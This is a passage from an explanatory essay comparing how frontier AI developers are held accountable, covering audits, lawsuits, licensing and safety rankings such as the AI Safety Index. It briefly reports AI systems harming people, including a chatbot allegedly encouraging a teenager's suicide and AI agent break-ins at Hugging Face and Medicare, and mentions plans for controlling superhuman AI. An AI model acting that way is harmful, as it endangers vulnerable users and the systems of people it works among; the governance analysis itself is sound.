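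Evaluators also see mostly what companies show them. Of the 24 incidents that METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* takes from public sources, 21 come from Anthropic's own reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. These counts depend on what each company published, so they can't show whose agents misbehave more often. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends specifying what developers must keep and hand over to investigators on request. Without such a rule, a company can limit an inquiry by not keeping the logs.

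Illinois will be the first state to require outside review. From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all the material it reasonably needs, and must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

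The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who will usually want to be hired again. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first, because financial auditors know little about AI safety and safety researchers have seldom done formal audits. The developer may also stop the auditor from taking notes or removing documents. Most importantly, the audit tests whether the developer follows its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could receive an excellent report on a dangerous model.

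### Courts and investors

Courts have the strongest powers of these forums. A plaintiff can obtain internal documents and question executives under oath, a jury can reach a public verdict, and damages have no fixed cap like California's $1 million. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI introduced parental controls within weeks of the lawsuit, a faster response than most regulators could have produced. It denied that it had caused Raine's death.

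Lawsuits over harm from AI often end before a court rules. In January 2026, Google and the chatbot company Character.AI agreed to settle several suits over harm to teenagers. A settlement can compensate a family, but it may keep documents from the case private and leave the law unclear for the next family that sues.

Lawsuits would work less well after a blackout. The victims would have to show that the model made a real difference to the attack, and the company would blame the attacker. American courts also often refuse compensation to people who lost only money, with no injury or damaged property, so many businesses that had to close might recover nothing. In the earlier example, the blackout cost the company $100 billion and everyone else $400 billion. If courts rejected most outsiders' claims, the company would bear less of that total, and an early release would look even better to its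 shareholders.

Securities law lets investors hold some AI developers accountable. Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX all have publicly traded shares, so they must regularly report their finances and main risks, and shareholders can sue if a misleading statement costs them money. If a listed company called a model safe while hiding a worrying test result, and its shares collapsed after a blackout linked to the model, its investors would have a plausible case. But the law protects them from being deceived about the value of their shares, so they would have little to sue over if the company had clearly disclosed the danger and released the model anyway. People who own no shares benefit mainly because they can read the same filings.

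### Public alternatives

Of these forums, only the federal government could reliably stop a release like the one in the power-grid case, and it acted against Fable 5 without a public standard. Some critics conclude that no private developer can be a sufficient steward, however good its charter or record, because decisions that could harm millions of people should not belong to a company.

Licensing would change the existing arrangement least. A developer would have to satisfy a public agency before releasing a model, as drug companies must before selling a medicine, so it would normally have to wait if a test was inconclusive. Altman suggested an agency of this kind to American senators in May 2023. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) now proposes a much weaker arrangement. It would strengthen CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre, and require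 it to evaluate models before release. But CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out.

A true licensing system would have its own problems. Large companies can afford the paperwork more easily than new competitors, and they could offer jobs to the officials who judge them. A licence required only for release would not have covered the Hugging Face or Medicare cases, because OpenAI had not released the agents involved. Licensing would also need to cover training and internal testing.

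A publicly owned AI developer would have no shareholders. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders have argued for a "public option", models that governments build and offer alongside commercial ones. SB 53 takes a modest step toward this with a plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, which will be built only if the legislature funds it. A public option might give people a more trustworthy assistant, but it would not restrain private labs. Restraining them would require governments to take over the frontier developers or forbid them to continue.

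The most ambitious proposals would have countries build the most powerful models together. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, with its members enforcing a ban on everyone else. Without competitors, the consortium could not justify neglecting safety to stay ahead. But the plan would work only if the United States and China both joined and each could check that the other had no secret project.

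The main objection to all this is that states abuse concentrated power too, and can be harder to hold to account than companies. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the leak until 1992. In the dispute over Claude, the American government wanted fewer limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons than the company did. If the government had owned Anthropic, there might have been nobody able to refuse.

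Democracies are better than this at exposing their own failures, as the Australian documents show, but their parliaments and courts usually see least in national security. That favours licensing over public ownership. Under licensing, the company could not release a model on its own, and the agency that could refuse the release would not have the model for its own use. The agency would need to publish its reasons and face appeals in court, or it would have the same fault as the order against Fable 5.

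## Criteria for comparing developers

No American agency licenses frontier models, so customers, investors, job applicants and voters have to compare the developers themselves. Several groups publish ratings that can help, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* is one of the most comprehensive. Its Summer 2026 edition, published in July, rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains.

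### The AI Safety Index

The evidence runs through June 3, 2026, and comes from company documents, news reports, benchmark results and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Each of the seven outside experts graded the companies in the domains closest to their own field. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score. An F counts as 0, a C as 2 and an A+ as 4.3.

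| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
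| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The risk assessment category covers how well a company tests for dangerous abilities. The current harms category covers safety benchmarks, privacy, military use and real incidents. The existential safety category covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and no company scored above a D+ in it. OpenAI missed an overall C+ by 0.02 points, and the institute's report lists its grade as a C in one place and a C+ in another.

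The reviewers found that none of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model being graded. In such a trial, some people attempt a safe imitation of a harmful task with the model's help and others attempt it without the model. This would be the most direct way to resolve the inconclusive test results in the power-grid case.

### Does the weighting matter?

The institute gives all six domains equal weight. Different weights would hardly matter for the five developers compared here, even to someone who cares mainly about governance or thinks talk of existential risk is overblown. In every domain, each developer's letter grade is at least as high as that of the next developer in this order: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI. No choice of weights can therefore put a developer behind one that comes later in the list.

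Letter grades hide small differences, however. Anthropic and OpenAI both got a C+ for risk assessment, but the institute says OpenAI led that domain, so its unrounded score must have been higher. The gap must be less than 0.4, because a score 0.4 higher would have earned a B-. Over all six domains, Anthropic's scores add up to about 2.3 more than OpenAI's. If it trailed by 0.4 on risk assessment, it would lead by an average of about 0.54 in the other five. Let *w* be the weight of risk assessment, with the other domains sharing the rest equally. OpenAI would come first only if:

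0.4*w* > 0.54(1 − *w*)

This means *w* must be above about 57%, compared with 17% in the institute's method. If OpenAI's lead in that domain is smaller than 0.4, *w* would have to be higher.

The weight given to each criterion affects the ranking more below the top three. On current harms alone, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud score higher than Meta. One reviewer called Meta "notorious for kids' safety issues" and cited a $375 million jury finding against it. Based on the letter grades, Z.ai would rank above Meta overall if current harms counted for about 44% of the total. A parent choosing a chatbot for a child might reasonably give current harms that much weight, though a company with fewer users may have had fewer chances to cause a scandal.

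### What the governance grades measure

The governance and accountability grades cover less of stewardship than their name suggests. Only one of the four indicators concerns a company's legal structure. The other three concern whistleblowing: whether the company publishes its policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated staff who spoke out. Each reviewer could decide how much weight to give each indicator.

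The evidence sheets gave reviewers very little information about the structure of some companies. Meta's entry reads "For-profit company", and Google DeepMind's adds only that it is part of Google. Neither entry mentions the founders' voting power. Anthropic's entry dates from summer 2025, so it describes the trust but not the founders' 50.1% of the general vote. OpenAI's entry leaves out the nine directors who sit on both of its boards.

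The whistleblowing evidence is much more detailed. The institute scored each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items, such as whether staff can report anonymously and whether the company monitors for retaliation afterwards. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. Anthropic's and Google's scores are too close to explain why Anthropic got a B for governance and Google DeepMind a C-, so the difference must come from the other indicators or from how reviewers weighed them.

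The individual scores can be more useful than the averages. Anthropic scored 0 for having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, while OpenAI and Google scored 10. An engineer in the power-grid case would need that channel if the chief executive were pushing for release. But the institute gave a 0 wherever it found no information, so Anthropic may have such a channel that it has not described.

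Anthropic's B and Google's C- for governance are weak evidence of whether anyone could stop either company's management from releasing a dangerous model.

### Other rankings

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, rates companies' published safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of these frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They assessed only what each company had written. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"), but a company could score well for setting a danger threshold even if it was too high to detect any danger.

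The median score was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would score 51%, so the low scores do not simply reflect an impossible standard.

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), from Stanford and other universities, checked whether 13 companies disclosed 100 pieces of information, including the sources of their training data, the energy they used and who their largest customers were. Only three of the 100 indicators deal with accountability. A company can earn a point for a figure it lacks by saying so and naming the supplier that has it.

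| Developer | AI Safety Index: overall practice | SaferAI: written commitments | Stanford: disclosure (rank among these five) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 1st |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 3rd |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20% | 2nd |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | 4th |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | 5th |

Meta ranks slightly above Google DeepMind on written commitments because its framework describes specific threats in more detail, while Google's relies more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". On disclosure, Meta's score fell from 60 out of 100 in 2024 to 31 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*. xAI tied for the lowest score, 14, and IBM, which makes smaller models for businesses, received the highest, 95. IBM's disclosure score is not evidence of restraint, since the company has faced little temptation to release a model that could attack a power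 grid.

Weighting affects SaferAI's results more than the institute's. Stelling and colleagues gave equal weight to four parts of each framework: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. OpenAI scored higher on the first two parts and Anthropic on the other two. Anthropic finished one percentage point ahead overall, mainly because it led by 14 points on governance. That lead is too small to justify choosing one company over the other, and it would disappear if the weight of governance were cut from 25% to 19% and the difference shared equally among the other parts.

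These scores also predate important changes. They cover the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that the company replaced in February 2026, when it dropped its pause commitment. SaferAI updated its ratings in July. The Stanford results cover models that companies have since replaced, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3.

All three rankings put Anthropic first and xAI last among the five, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the rankings were independent. The institute based its safety-frameworks domain on SaferAI's indicators and evidence, although its own reviewers assigned the grades. All three groups also rely heavily on what companies choose to publish.

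### How far to trust the rankings

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. For example, Anthropic and Meta told it that they had implemented most of their safety frameworks, while the sheets list OpenAI and Google DeepMind as still in progress. Anthropic and Meta may have been further along, or the other two may have judged their own progress more strictly.

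Relying on disclosure also makes it hard to tell bad practice from silence. xAI fell from a D to an F in the first edition for which it didn't answer the survey. Not answering is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that xAI's safety work got worse. The institute also can't grade any company on some vital matters, including how much the company spends on protecting its models from theft.

Expert discretion has a similar drawback. Reviewers can recognise an empty policy that would satisfy a checklist, but two reviewers can weigh the same facts differently. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see whether a C reflects agreement or an average of a B and a D.

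The institute's campaigning on AI risk also affects what it measures, since one indicator records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Some reviewers are campaigners too. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, which advocates AI regulation, and David Krueger called the companies' lack of progress on safety plans "scandalous". These views probably lower every company's grades, and they may explain why existential safety is a separate domain. They are less likely to explain the ranking, since the five developers would be in the same order without that domain.

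Other raters have conflicts of interest. SaferAI helped the Emirati company G42 write its safety framework, which then ranked third of the twelve. Kevin Klyman, a lead author of the Stanford study, took a job at Google in October 2025, after his team had finalised the scores. Each group disclosed its conflict, and neither is evidence that anyone changed a score.

Finally, the institute's evidence ends in early June, so its grades leave out the Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins, OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic's stock market listing and training delay.

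### Why an average can hide a fatal weakness

An average lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. This is misleading when every part has to work, though it is reasonable for a school report, since a pupil who is bad at French can still be good at physics.

A company will stop the release in the power-grid case only if its tests detect the danger, the result reaches someone with the power to act, that person decides to stop the release, and the decision survives pressure from staff and investors. Suppose one company has a 70% chance of getting each step right, independently of the others. Its average across the four steps is 70%, but its chance of stopping the release is 0.7⁴, or 24%. A second company always gets the first three steps right, but its chief executive can overrule anyone. Its average is 75%, but it has no chance of stopping a release that he wants.

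Anthropic's overall grade of C+ combines a B+ for sharing information with a D+ for existential safety. Publishing good documents can't compensate for lacking an adequate plan to control a model more capable than its makers. Likewise, a veto does little to restrain someone who can abolish it.

It is better to look at each protection separately and ask whether any single failure would defeat the others.

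### Eight criteria

The following criteria cover the pressures on a developer, the rules that restrain it, and the evidence that those rules work.

| Criterion | Question | Evidence that would answer it | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue conflicts | Does the company earn more by acting against the people its AI affects? | Revenue by source; how it charges advertisers; outside comparisons of answers with and without ads | Most revenue comes from advertisers, or they can pay to appear in answers |
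| Dependence on capital | Could it withhold its best model for six months without asking investors for money? | Cash, spending and contractual commitments; conditions on its funding | It is already short of money |
| Legal purpose | Must directors put public safety ahead of profit, and can an outsider enforce this? | Charter; agreements with public officials; court rulings | Only shareholders can sue, and only over their own interests |
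| Independent power to stop a release | Can someone who gains nothing from a release block it in time? | A written veto; direct access to test results; technical staff; past use | Executives have the last word |
| Resistance to amendment | Who could remove these protections, and would the public know beforehand? | Voting thresholds; notice periods; expiry dates | The people the rules restrain can delete them alone |
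| Promises kept at a cost | Has it kept a specific promise when breaking it would have paid? | Dated promises; later conduct; estimates of the cost | It drops promises when they are about to apply |
| Outside verification | Can independent experts check its safety claims before release and publish their findings? | Evaluators' contracts, pay and publication rights; audits | The company controls what evaluators see or say |
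| Consequences for failure | Could outsiders impose a penalty that outweighs the gain from carelessness? | Laws; lawsuits; past penalties; who can dismiss the chief executive | Penalties are trivial, and nobody can remove the person responsible |

The criteria barely measure the quality of a company's tests, so a developer could satisfy all eight and still miss a danger through incompetence. The institute's risk-assessment grades are a useful supplement. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar grades, well above those of Meta and xAI.

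### The five developers compared

In the table below, "good" means public evidence mostly supports a reassuring answer, "mixed" means it points both ways or leaves a serious gap, and "poor" means the sign of failure is present or the protection is missing. "Unknown" means there is too little public evidence to judge. An asterisk marks an entry that depends mainly on a company's own statement.

| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
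|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue conflicts | Mixed: no ads*, but earns money only from models it releases | Mixed: sells ads, which it says do not affect answers* | Poor: ads bring in most of its parent's revenue | Poor: relies on ads and uses chats to target them | Poor: Musk planned to sell places in Grok's suggestions* |
| Dependence on capital | Mixed: plenty of cash, huge computing commitments | Poor: large losses, urgently raising money | Good: profitable parent | Good: profitable without AI | Mixed: parent has other businesses, but AI loses billions |
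| Legal purpose | Mixed: allows caution but rarely requires it | Good: only the mission counts on safety issues, and a state official can enforce this | Poor: ordinary corporation | Poor: ordinary corporation | Poor: gave up its public purpose in 2024 |
| Independent power to stop a release | Mixed: a trust can replace directors but has no veto | Mixed: a committee has a veto but apparently few staff | Unknown: unclear whether anyone can overrule executives | Poor: company leaders decide | Poor: no known body |
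| Resistance to amendment | Mixed: founders need allies to remove the trust | Mixed: changes require notice to a state official, but the two boards overlap | Poor: can rewrite its own framework | Poor: can rewrite its own framework | Poor: dropped its legal status without public notice |
| Promises kept at a cost | Mixed: refused the Pentagon's terms, dropped its pause commitment | Mixed: shelved a finished model, missed its computing pledge | Poor: weakened its pause commitment, no costly promise known | Poor: weakened its pause commitment, no costly promise known | Poor: missed its own deadline for a safety policy |
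| Outside verification | Mixed: published outside reviews, no full audit | Mixed: outside testing on the company's terms | Mixed: pays outside testers, no formal audit | Mixed: outside testers had early access*, terms unclear | Unknown: did not answer the institute's 2026 survey |
| Consequences for failure | Mixed: directors can dismiss the chief executive, but fines are small | Mixed: states are suing, with no ruling yet | Mixed: lawsuits, and a chief executive who can lose his job | Poor: nobody can dismiss Zuckerberg | Poor: nobody can dismiss Musk |

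Outside reviewers have publicly disagreed with Anthropic, which is a good sign. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticised the company's February risk report for overlooking that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. But one of the institute's reviewers noted that Anthropic had no independent audit. OpenAI disclosed that its outside testing finished only after "some period of broad internal use", so the testers could not have prevented harm inside the company during that time.

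xAI's record on promises is worse than a missed deadline suggests. Stelling and colleagues report that Grok 4 exceeded the thresholds for cyberattacks in xAI's draft safety policy, and that the final policy, published a month after the model's release, left those thresholds out. xAI may have had technical reasons for removing them, but a company that deletes a limit just after passing it invites the obvious suspicion.

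The row on stopping a release covers only bodies within each company's structure, but the federal government has also restrained both leading labs. Besides the order against Claude Fable 5, it asked OpenAI to limit an early version of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while officials assessed the model (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #77*). OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9. There is no published standard for such interventions, so nobody can count on officials to intervene next time.

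Developers differ in the consequences they face, and OpenAI is under the most legal pressure. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October over claims that ChatGPT harms minors, a month before California sued over the Hugging Face break-in. A large penalty can matter little to a large company. The $375 million jury finding against Meta, for example, is less than 1% of what the company spent on share buybacks in 2021.

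### Reading the comparison

The index ranks the five companies in a fixed order, but under these criteria the order depends on which ones the reader thinks matter most. Google DeepMind and Meta do better than Anthropic and OpenAI on dependence on capital and worse on most other criteria. Anthropic does better than OpenAI on capital and worse on legal purpose. A reader who thinks companies break promises because they run short of money therefore has more reason to worry about OpenAI, while Anthropic is the greater worry for a reader who thinks legal obligations make companies keep their promises.

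Small changes in judgment can affect the result. No court has yet tested the rule that OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission when deciding safety issues, so a sceptic could rate it "mixed". Anthropic would then score at least as high as OpenAI on every row. Conversely, someone could rate OpenAI's committee above Anthropic's trust because the committee has a veto.

Which criteria matter most also depends on the purpose of the comparison. A person choosing a chatbot for shopping advice should look mainly at revenue conflicts. A hospital signing a five-year contract should also ask whether the developer will run out of money. For the power-grid case, the most important rows are the power to stop a release and outside verification, and no company earns a "good" on either.

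Criteria like these could reward elaborate structures. Anthropic and OpenAI have trusts, committees and special shares to describe, but a well-run division of an ordinary company might make equally careful decisions without them. For this reason, three of the eight criteria concern conduct, outside checks and consequences, which any company could satisfy. For example, a company could sign a contract that gives an independent evaluator the right to publish before each release, without changing its charter.

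The unknown entries call for a different response from the poor ones. Treating them as failures, as the institute did by giving zero for missing information, encourages disclosure but can misdescribe a company that is merely secretive. Ignoring them would reward secrecy. For someone deciding whether to rely on a developer, an unknown should count as a reason to wait. Google could easily resolve its unknown entry by naming the body that can halt a release and stating who, if anyone, can overrule it.
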